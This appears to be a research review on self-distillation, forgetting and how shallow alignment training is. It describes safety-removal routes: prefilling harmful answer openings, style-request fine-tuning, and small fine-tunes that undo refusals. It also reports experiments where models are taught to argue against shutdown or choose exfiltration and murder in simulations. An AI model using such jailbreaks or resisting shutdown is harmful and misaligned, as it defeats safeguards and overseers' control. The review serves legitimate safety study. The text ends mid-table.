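Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, but developers often have only examples of good answers, and ordinary SFT on those examples is off-policy. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* uses the examples on-policy by giving them only to a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the model being trained. That model, the student, is given only the prompt and writes a response. At every point in the response, the teacher computes how likely each possible next token is. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the student writes new responses for the next step.

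The method depends on the teacher being correct and close to the student. In a test of choosing the correct software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher diverged from the starting model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT.

Self-distillation also taught the model new facts. The researchers collected articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and generated questions about them. After SFT, the model got 80% of the direct questions entirely right, compared with 89% after self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 80% after SFT and 98% after self-distillation. Of the tests in these studies, the indirect questions come closest to showing whether a lesson carries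 over, but they tested facts, not values.

When one model learned three skills in sequence, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills and SFT did not. Having a good teacher doesn't fully explain self-distillation's advantage, because in the tool-use task, students that trained on a fixed set of the teacher's responses did worse than students that trained on their own responses.

Training this way takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration. On chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse than with SFT, while one with 14 billion did seven points better. The students sometimes picked up phrases like "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

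Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got much worse results from a closely related method in which the teacher sees feedback or a solution. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. Self-distillation learned fastest at first, raising the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, the mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and the tool use score had fallen from 48.9% at the start to 9.9%. A version whose teacher followed the student more quickly collapsed to near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

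Both methods trained on the student's fresh responses, so on-policy training alone cannot prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the teacher's feedback on every token. This feedback repeatedly trains the teacher's flaws into the student, and updating the teacher from the student then reinforces them in the teacher. In single-task trials, they reduced the problem by keeping the teacher fixed between occasional updates.

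### What the speed figures compare

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response and learns from the scores that a teacher, usually a different model, gives each token. A token's score is higher the more probable it is under the teacher relative to the student.

Thinking Machines tested the method's speed in a matched comparison. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same starting model. The copy matched the teacher's performance in fewer than 10 steps. Thinking Machines estimates that the method needed 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning.

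These figures leave out the training needed to produce the teacher. Reinforcement learning had to find a good way of solving the problems, which distillation then only had to copy. Distillation also scores each token, whereas reinforcement learning scores only the whole response. Both methods trained the student on text it had just generated, so the test can't show whether a model learns faster from its own text than from text produced by others.

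A second comparison comes closer to that question. After SFT on 400,000 responses from another model, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 60% on a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps. Thinking Machines estimated that more SFT would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation to get there, but it extrapolated this from a trend extended to two million prompts and didn't run the additional SFT, so the comparison is weak evidence about speed.

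Thinking Machines has more direct evidence on recovering lost abilities. Training Qwen3-8B only on company documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. When chat answers sampled from the original model made up 30% of the training data, the score fell only to 79%. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved less of this ability. Thinking Machines then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the trained model using general chat prompts, which raised the score from 79% to 83%. The model kept what it had learned from the documents, and its score on questions about them rose from 36% to 41%.

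### When fixed samples do better

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) compared two versions of distillation in 17 pairs of students and teachers. In 14 pairs, reusing a fixed set of responses that the student wrote before training gave better final results than having the student write new ones throughout. Training with the fixed set was also up to 11.4 times faster. Chen and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that samples should be as fresh as possible.

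For example, Qwen3-1.7B started with an average of 9.0% on four mathematics competitions. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as its teacher, it reached 26.2% after training on fresh responses and 39.8% after training on fixed ones. The fresh responses could be up to 16,000 tokens long, which probably lowered the first score. When both versions had a limit of about 4,000 tokens, training on fixed responses still led to a score 9.5 points higher.

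The advantage depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured this by the overlap between the student's 64 most likely next tokens and the teacher's. The less they overlapped, the more the fixed responses helped (correlation −0.73). At an overlap of about 60% the gain was usually large, and at 89% there was practically none. According to the researchers, a student unlike its teacher writes longer and stranger responses as training goes on. The teacher then has to score text it would never have written, and its scores become a poor guide. The student's early responses are shorter and easier for the teacher to judge.

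The fixed text still had to come from the student, since the teacher's responses gave worse results. The text also had to be reasonably good. When the student was a pretrained model without any assistant training, its early responses were too weak, and training on fresh ones worked better.

This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues trained models to imitate their own correct answers and looked for damage to other abilities. Zhao and colleagues mainly measured improvement in mathematics, and also checked programming. Their teacher could lower the probability of a token in the fixed text as well as raise it. Fresh samples may well protect old abilities better even where fixed ones teach the new task better.

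### Preservation or failure to learn

In the main comparisons, models that stayed close to the old model still learned the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models with equal accuracy on that task, and self-distillation from demonstrations usually beat SFT both on the task and in what it preserved. But the old model could already produce the wanted behaviour, either in some of its samples or when shown a demonstration. Self-distillation had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first, and the researchers concluded that the method struggles when a task requires a fundamental change in how a model writes.

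The same procedure can restore one behaviour and erase another. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a small model at mathematics, then distilled its earlier version into it. The model lost all of its gains. Distilling from a larger relative of the earlier version lowered it to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. Thinking Machines had used essentially the same procedure to recover instruction following. Returning a model to its old behaviour counts as recovery only if the developer wanted that behaviour. If a model flatters its users, a method that keeps it close to its starting point will tend to preserve the flattery as well as its skill at arithmetic.

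Li and colleagues also found that a student model may learn little from a teacher similar to it. Larger models from the student's own family, trained in the same way, improved the student only slightly despite their higher scores. Versions of those larger models given further reinforcement learning improved it much more.

All of these studies used tasks whose answers could be checked by a program or against a reference text. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their measures of forgetting, so their results bear on whether a model keeps safe behaviour it already has. None of the experiments tried to teach a value and then tested the model's choices in unfamiliar situations.

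When training is meant to teach a value, less change in the model's other behavior might even be a drawback. A developer teaching a model to use software tools wants its chemistry skills to stay the same, but one using conversations about diaries to teach it to respect privacy also wants it to handle an office inbox differently. The smallest change that produces good answers about diaries may not affect how the model handles the inbox, and that would count as a success on a benchmark for forgetting.

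## How much of alignment training is a change of style

If all alignment training changed little besides style, it would hardly matter for teaching values whether a model trained on its own text or someone else's. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar view of alignment, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For example, a pretrained model given a question about omelettes might continue with a recipe, more questions or a forum argument, and alignment makes it reliably produce the recipe.

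### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea that alignment training mainly changes a model's style. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, on only 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with answers from commercial models of April 2023. They judged its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent turns in dialogue from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are probably too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, which suggests that it had learned much of this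 ability in pretraining.

The original evidence for superficial alignment came from training a model on text written almost entirely by people rather than by the model itself. So if the change was superficial, the model's familiarity with the text can't have been the reason.

Perplexity was also a poor guide to progress. As training went on, the model's perplexity on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers outside the training set rose, which is normally a sign that a model is memorising its examples, but the quality of its own answers improved. The researchers therefore chose the final version by reading its answers to 50 prompts.

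Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples showed the assistant declining a harmful request in full or in part. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It failed more often when the user left the intent implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended a sedative. Thirteen examples may be enough to teach a model how to word a refusal, but they didn't teach this one to reliably recognize harm that the user hadn't spelled out.

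### Comparing models token by token

Zhou and colleagues relied on how little training they needed to infer what it changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing models before and after training. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the pretrained Llama 2 the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The pretrained model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The results were similar for two other pairs of models.

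The tokens that shifted were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with words from warnings and refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that stated the facts of an answer rarely shifted, and the differences got smaller later in the response.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without any training. They put instructions and three examples in an assistant's style before each prompt. With these additions, the pretrained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on the researchers' own test, which scored answers for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

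The count of shifted tokens probably understates the change, because the pretrained model predicted each token after seeing the chat model's preceding words. After "I'm sorry, but I", almost any model would predict "cannot". Writing on its own, the pretrained model might have started with "Sure" and given a completely different answer. Lin and colleagues also classed safety disclaimers as stylistic, but when a user asks for help with a crime, "cannot" is the decision to refuse. Their figures fit both the view that alignment changed only the model's manner and the view that it changed a few decisions that settle the rest of the answer.

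### What more examples add

If alignment only selects a format, performance should level off after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked this on tasks that can be scored objectively, including arithmetic, programming and questions that take several steps of reasoning. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples, up to 7,500 for arithmetic. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

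P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data then multiplies accuracy by the same factor. A law like this has to break down before accuracy reaches 100%, but it held well past the point where 1,000 examples should have been enough.

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling up to the full training set. A model trained on 100 examples therefore formatted its answers properly but still got many wrong.

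The researchers also report that the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors very closely, with an r² of 0.98 in arithmetic. That proves little, since the r² for formatting errors was 0.93. The fact that the two kinds of error stopped falling at different points is better evidence.

They then trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task in question. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, using the instructions Zhou and colleagues had written for their judges.

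| Test | Measure | LIMA's examples | Examples of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | Correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School arithmetic | Preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | Correct | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions | Preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

In arithmetic, the judge nearly always preferred the model that was wrong more often, apparently because that model answered like a chatbot. On the multi-step questions, the judge's preferences agreed with accuracy, so this kind of judge isn't always misled. An answer key exposed the mistake in arithmetic, but ethical questions have no such key, so a warm, well-organised answer could win because of its style.

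Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They also found that training on multi-step questions helped a model absorb and use news from after its pretraining, which counts against the claim that a model's usable knowledge is fixed by then. Their arithmetic results don't settle whether 7,500 examples gave the models new reasoning ability or better access to ability they already had, because accuracy would rise in both cases.

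### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part by allowing training to change nothing else. Most of a language model consists of layers that combine information from different tokens. At each position they produce a list of numbers, h, that summarises the text so far. A last layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get the logits. The researchers took a pretrained Llama 2, froze everything in it, and trained only an addition to that matrix:

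logits = (W + ΔW) h

They trained ΔW by reducing the KL divergence between the altered model's next-token probabilities and those of the chat version of the same model. They didn't use outside examples, which might have added new knowledge. ΔW can make "To find" more likely than a heading at the start of an answer, but it can't change how the model combines the numbers in an arithmetic problem, because that happens before the last layer.

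| Test | Model size | Pretrained | New output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School arithmetic, correct | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful requests, harmful answers | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, harmful answers | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

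Across both model sizes, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in arithmetic and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. It recovered all of the gain in safety and on a separate test of toxic language.

In one arithmetic problem, a customer buys donuts, cupcakes and cheesecakes for $204, $160 and $330. The pretrained model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it worked out the three amounts correctly, step by step, but gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the right total, $694. The new layer supplied the orderly layout, which helped, but adding the amounts depends on the frozen layers.

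In the safety test, the altered model refused harmful requests but still answered arithmetic problems. Since the last layer can only act on what h already contains, the frozen layers must have distinguished the two kinds of request before any alignment. Alignment connected that distinction to a refusal, a small change in the network that greatly changed the model's conduct, so the result doesn't show that refusing is merely a matter of style. However, the test used openly harmful questions, and refusing disguised requests might well require more than a new output layer.

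Chen and Perin's team also tried the two methods that need fewer resources on the 7B model. The prompt from Lin and colleagues cut harmful answers from 66% to 7% but hardly helped with arithmetic. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples raised harmful answers to 84%, presumably because a model that learns to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too, unless its training data strongly discourage this.

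When a little further fine-tuning had undone a model's safety training, attaching the new layer containing the extracted change restored 88% of the lost effect. Chen, Perin and colleagues present this as an advantage of keeping the superficial part separate. It also means that this kind of safety is shallow, in that it is easy to remove.

### Superficiality as the length of a program

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which can refer to few examples, few altered weights or no training at all. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these with a single quantity. A task T consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

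C(T, δ) = min { length of P : score of P ≥ δ }

The complexity given a model, C(T, δ | θ), is the same except that the program can use the model's weights θ without counting their length. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that for many useful tasks C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small. For example, a program that solves school arithmetic problems from scratch would have to handle ordinary English, but one that can use a pretrained model might need only a good prompt.

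No procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit, so the researchers searched for short ones. Some contained a prompt, some contained weights to add to the model, and some contained training examples and the code to fine-tune on them. The researchers compressed the prompts and examples with the model itself, so text that the model gives a probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits. In the diary example, "Ask her first" has a probability of 0.125 and takes 3 bits, while "Seek her leave" has a probability of 0.001 and takes about 10. The length of a program that contains compressed text is therefore largely the model's loss on that text, measured in bits, and programs that use the model's own text are short.

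The programs were very short. Without modification, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the arithmetic problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Reaching the best score sometimes took a far larger program. The pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, peaked at 58.4%, which took a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers' post-training, it could reach 82.8%, and programs larger than about a kilobyte made little further difference. The developers had included the arithmetic training set in post-training, which may explain part of this.

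This definition includes the target level of performance, which mostly removes the conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues. A task can be simple at 72% accuracy and complex at 90%, so a few examples can achieve a lot while thousands more still help. Small datasets, small weight changes and clever prompts, each the basis of an argument in this debate, are different ways of finding short programs under this definition.

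The definition also weakens the conclusion that Chen and Perin's team drew about reasoning. A new output layer for Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, so it is a long program. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, it gave lower accuracy than much shorter programs of other kinds. A poor result from the output layer alone therefore doesn't show that alignment has to add much information, because the last layer may just be a bad place to add it.

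The researchers set no length below which a change counts as superficial, and they have no way to measure how complex a task is without a model. A short program also doesn't imply a shallow change in any of the three senses that matter for values. For example, "Respect people's privacy" is 24 characters long. If a model read that sentence and then protected diaries, inboxes and medical records under pressure, its privacy training would be superficial by this definition even though it had worked.

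### When another model's text changes the style

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that training on unfamiliar text doesn't change a model more deeply just because the loss on it is high. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on conversations people had with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's, and at first the researchers were impressed too.

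More specific tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitating model also used one 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7B model's score fell from 17% to 10%. Training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs of the same type as the test raised the score to 22%, so imitation could work on a narrow task. According to Gudibande and colleagues, a modest amount of fine-tuning can't give the smaller model ChatGPT's knowledge, so the model learns to sound knowledgeable.

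The imitating models also produced less toxic language, which the researchers count as part of ChatGPT's style. That may be right, but their test could not distinguish a model that had adopted ChatGPT's phrasing from one that had become less inclined to insult people.

The May 2026 study that included pirate talk and lists of three-digit numbers also found a change of style in models that did have the ability in question. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to general chat prompts. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and instruction following mostly held up. Some models did much worse in competition mathematics, and on one of the two mathematics tests the losses were larger on harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the training prompts made no difference.

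One of the four explanations the researchers considered was that the learner had imitated a weaker model. This can't fully explain the lower scores, because training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also lowered the scores of Qwen models weaker than either. Across all the pairs, the trend predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and learner were equally good.

Perplexity was only weakly linked to damage, and the number lists had a mild effect. Both results count against another possible explanation, that surprising text changes the weights erratically. A third possible explanation is noise in the weights. The experiment with two labelled modes counted against it, but in that experiment the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights, Llama 3.3 70B got worse under both labels, so noise or something like it may contribute to the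 damage in some models.

They favoured the remaining explanation, that the learner had taken on a way of reasoning that it was bad at using. Qwen models normally set out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas. After training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B they stopped doing so, and had to solve hard problems in a manner that their earlier training had never practised. The evidence came from several interventions:

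- Training on chat answers that the learner had written before the damage, none of them chosen for mathematics, usually restored most of the lost ability quickly.
- When the researchers started a damaged Qwen model's solution with some of the original model's text, its score recovered much faster than Llama models improved with the same help.
- Some Qwen models can reason at length before they answer or skip that step. Training them on another model's answers with the reasoning switched off did less damage when the researchers switched it back on for the test.
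- Showing the learner examples of the teacher's answers during training, and removing them for the test, reduced the damage in two large models but did less for two others. Examples from a different model did not help.

The researchers describe each piece of evidence as weak alone. The quick recovery is the strongest evidence that the ability had survived, since a small set of chat answers can't teach competition mathematics. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because training on the old model's text would pull the learner back towards all of its old behaviour, not only its style. The test with reasoning switched off examines style more specifically, because it kept the teacher's style out of the part of the response where the model does the mathematics.

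In follow-up experiments in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) had different models rewrite the same advice. GPT-4.1 wrote the original advice, which showed concern for animal welfare, and either GPT-4.1 or the learner, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrote it to bring out the reasons. The learner kept more of its ability to answer difficult science questions after training on its own rewrites than after training on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered that ability, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved it. How closely the writing resembled the learner's own seems to have mattered more than how capable the writer was.

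However, the model's concern for animals was stronger after training on GPT-4.1's rewrites than on its own. The same happened when the researchers taught a model to argue against being shut down. Unfamiliar text thus reduced the model's ability somewhat and changed its expressed attitudes more than its own text did. A small model may have written weaker arguments for animals, so the experiment can't show that the unfamiliar wording caused the difference.

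### What follows for values

Most of these experiments measured a skill or the rate of refusal, and neither is a good substitute for measuring values. A short fine-tuning run may not be able to add the computation that arithmetic requires. But changing a value may only require the model to make different use of distinctions it already draws. For example, the frozen layers could already recognise a harmful request. Training could therefore change a model's values a great deal even if it adds little ability.

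Refusal is closer to a value, but it can depend on superficial features of a request. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless requests for a particular style of answer, such as a list or a poem, made it more likely to comply with harmful requests for the same style. A model that had learned to avoid causing harm would not comply with a harmful request just because it asked for a list.

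In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the positions that models take on contested questions, which are nearer to values. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Fine-tuning changed these positions early, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, Llama 3 3B became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral when it trained on WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and its neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When it trained on Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers, its neutrality barely changed and its support rose by 15 points.

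Training on WildChat, whose answers came from GPT-3.5 rather than from the models being trained, made those models neutral within a few hundred steps. Bhatia and colleagues suggest this happened because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. The shift may be a change in values or only in style, since "There are arguments on both sides" is both a stance and a stock phrase. We can't tell from a model's answer to a direct question alone whether it now weighs immigration differently or has picked up GPT-3.5's caution.

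The next stage of training usually takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. Bhatia and colleagues found that this changed the models' positions little when they used a standard dataset, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Their explanation is that the two responses in a pair usually take the same position, so the preference carries no information about it. When they built pairs whose responses took different positions, the models' positions changed. Filtering a model's own samples likewise provides no information about which position to take when every sample is neutral.

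Even a formatting habit can fail to generalize to new subjects. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers that ended with the result in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer also began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence in the same place raised it to 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain. A stylistic change can therefore be narrow or general, depending on details of the training text, and a change in values could also be narrow.

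Training on another model's text did not guarantee a lasting change either. De la Fuente and Conmy took a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had fine-tuned in an attempt to make it less self-interested, using responses from Claude that applied a philosophy of impermanence. They measured how often it chose murder or exfiltration, such as smuggling out data, in simulated scenarios. They then trained it further on Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts. At the worst point, it had lost 88% of its improvement. A second version, which had also been trained on documents about the philosophy before fine-tuning, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. In both versions, scores on science questions recovered as the misconduct returned. In a separate test, mixing Qwen's own answers with Claude's from the start preserved most of the science ability and kept misconduct low.

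## Which words in a response carry the learning

If a few words determine how a response turns out, training may only need to change how the model predicts those words, and a model that already predicts the other words will learn little from them. This is the most direct way that easy-to-fit text could lead to shallow learning. Researchers have studied it mainly in refusals, where the deciding words usually come first and are easy to spot.

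### The opening of a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the pretrained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their chat versions on 330 harmful requests. Llama's chat version began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same opening cut the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal, so alignment only has to teach it to start one.

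The researchers then ran the pretrained and chat versions of each model on harmful answers to the same requests and measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at every position. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A little way into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to the pretrained model's, so it tended to continue the answer. When the researchers made the chat models start with longer parts of a harmful answer, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50%.

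Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful reply. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have done after a different opening. Training a model on its own text has the same weakness if the developer keeps only the good responses, because hardly any of them will start badly and then recover.

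The earlier filter calculation shows how selection produces this pattern. Suppose a developer samples answers from the pretrained Llama and keeps the safe ones, 31.4% of the total. The gap between the filtered target and the model is −log 0.314, or 1.16 nats for a whole response. Each word of a safe response contributes

log [P(safe | text including this word) / P(safe | text before this word)]

and these contributions add up to the whole gap. The opening "I apologize, but I cannot" raises the chance of a safe answer from 31.4% to 97.9%, so it accounts for 1.14 of the 1.16 nats. All the words after it share the remaining 0.02. The example treats average rates as if they held for every request, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Once the outcome is settled, the filtered text continues just as the model would have continued it, and there is nothing left to learn.

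Later measurements show a similar decline. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the divergence between the aligned and pretrained Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 further on. But if the divergence stayed at 0.5 through a 300-token response, the later tokens would account for most of the total change.

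The learning also need not be concentrated at the start of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a system in which the model assesses a conversation before deciding whether to help. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked around the token that states the decision, and then faded. The change seems to be concentrated around the decision, wherever it comes in the response. For a model working through an office inbox, the deciding token might be part of the command that opens a private letter, after a long stretch of harmless planning.

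### Why the rest of a refusal teaches little

In June 2026, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offered a mathematical account of this concentration. They define autoregressive consistency as a model's near-certainty about how a text goes on once it has begun. Let x be the request and y the response. For any small number ε, there must be a position t_c such that at every later position t the pretrained model gives the actual next token a probability

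p(next token | x, first t tokens of y) > 1 − ε

Their assumption is that pretrained models have this property on the texts used in safety training, both refusals and harmful answers. When a model is almost certain of the next token, small changes to its logits hardly alter its probabilities. From this the researchers derive a bound on how strongly the later probabilities respond to a change in the weights:

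‖∇p‖ < C√(2ε)

C is a limit on how strongly the logits respond. With ε at 0.01, the bound is 0.14C. The gradient of the SFT loss then comes mainly from the tokens before t_c, as the token gradient formula would suggest. The same holds for training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Lyu and colleagues also prove that the model's later predictions stay close to the pretrained model's over many training steps, but the proof requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows, which limits how far the weights can move in total.

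The researchers checked the assumption on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, using the pretrained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 instead of near 1. They call this evidence for a soft version of their assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many different words would fit.

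The mismatch matters more than this bound suggests. The bound comes from the matrix that converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities, whose norm never exceeds 0.5. Once the token's probability drops below 0.875, √(2ε) is greater than 0.5, so the bound adds no constraint. A token with a probability of 0.5 also still gets half the largest possible gradient on its logit, and a refusal can contain hundreds of such tokens.

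When a model trains on its own samples, the updates cancel out on average. Once a refusal has begun, the rest of a filtered response is almost exactly such a sample, so its later words teach the model little, even if the model was not nearly certain of each one. The later words of a refusal written by a person or another model do produce a gradient, though perhaps mostly towards that writer's style. The idea that the opening words carry most of the learning therefore fits a model's own text better than text written by others.

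Bach and colleagues give a rival explanation, in which the signal weakens with position because later words depend on a longer context. A surprising word late in a response should produce a large gradient according to Lyu and colleagues, but a small one according to Bach and colleagues. The measurements by Qi and colleagues can't settle which explanation is right. When they fine-tuned Llama's chat version on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were both highest over the first few tokens, so the early words were also the surprising ones.

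Bach and colleagues also tested whether alignment had affected the model beyond the opening tokens. At each step of generation, they penalised tokens that the pretrained model favoured more than the aligned model did, mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. When the first four tokens were forced, the penalty cut the share of harmful outputs from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on other tests changed by less than two points. The penalty amplifies differences that alignment has already made, so alignment must have weakly taught the model to avoid harmful outputs after the opening too. The researchers also take the penalised tokens as a sign of incomplete learning, which is less convincing. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does.

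### Correcting a model's own responses

SFT gives the deciding words no special weight. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that this remains a problem even when the model wrote the text. They compare their method with ThinkSafe, which Lee and colleagues published in January 2026. In ThinkSafe, the model answers harmful requests under an added instruction to refuse, a classifier called Llama Guard removes unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest without the instruction. It answers harmless requests as usual. The training text is therefore off-policy, even though the model wrote it.

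Fu and colleagues' own method, OPSA, is self-distillation with a safety prompt c as the extra context and a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher. For a request q and the student's response y, training reduces the divergence between their next-token probabilities, summed over every position t:

Σₜ KL( teacher given c, q and y so far ‖ student given q and y so far )

averaged over the responses that the student currently writes. For harmful requests, c steers the teacher towards refusal, and for harmless ones a different prompt steers it towards helping. In practice, the researchers used an equal mixture of this divergence and the one in the opposite direction. Wherever the teacher and student already agree, the loss is near zero, so the training concentrates on the words where the safety prompt makes a difference.

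The method can teach only what the prompt brings out. To choose a good prompt, the researchers wrote 30 candidates and computed a "teacher flip rate" for each, the share of harmful requests on which the prompt turned the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained three models with three prompts each, using prompts with flip rates from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher flip rate led to less harmful behaviour after training. Three prompts would fall into this order by chance one time in six, but all three models are less likely to show the same order by chance.

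Fu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B with and without the prompt on 500 of the model's own responses to harmful requests, to see where the prompt makes a difference. The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and had died down after about 30. It was especially large on words that begin compliant answers, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and on formatting marks, such as the asterisks that start a bold title. ThinkSafe training reduced the divergence on several of the compliant openings but less on the formatting marks, and OPSA came closer to the teacher on both. OPSA trains directly on this kind of divergence, so that result alone is weak evidence about behaviour.

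The behavioural results are more informative. The safety score below is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusing harmless requests. The reasoning score is the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. R1-Distill models are small reasoning models from DeepSeek.

| Model | Safety before | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
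|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
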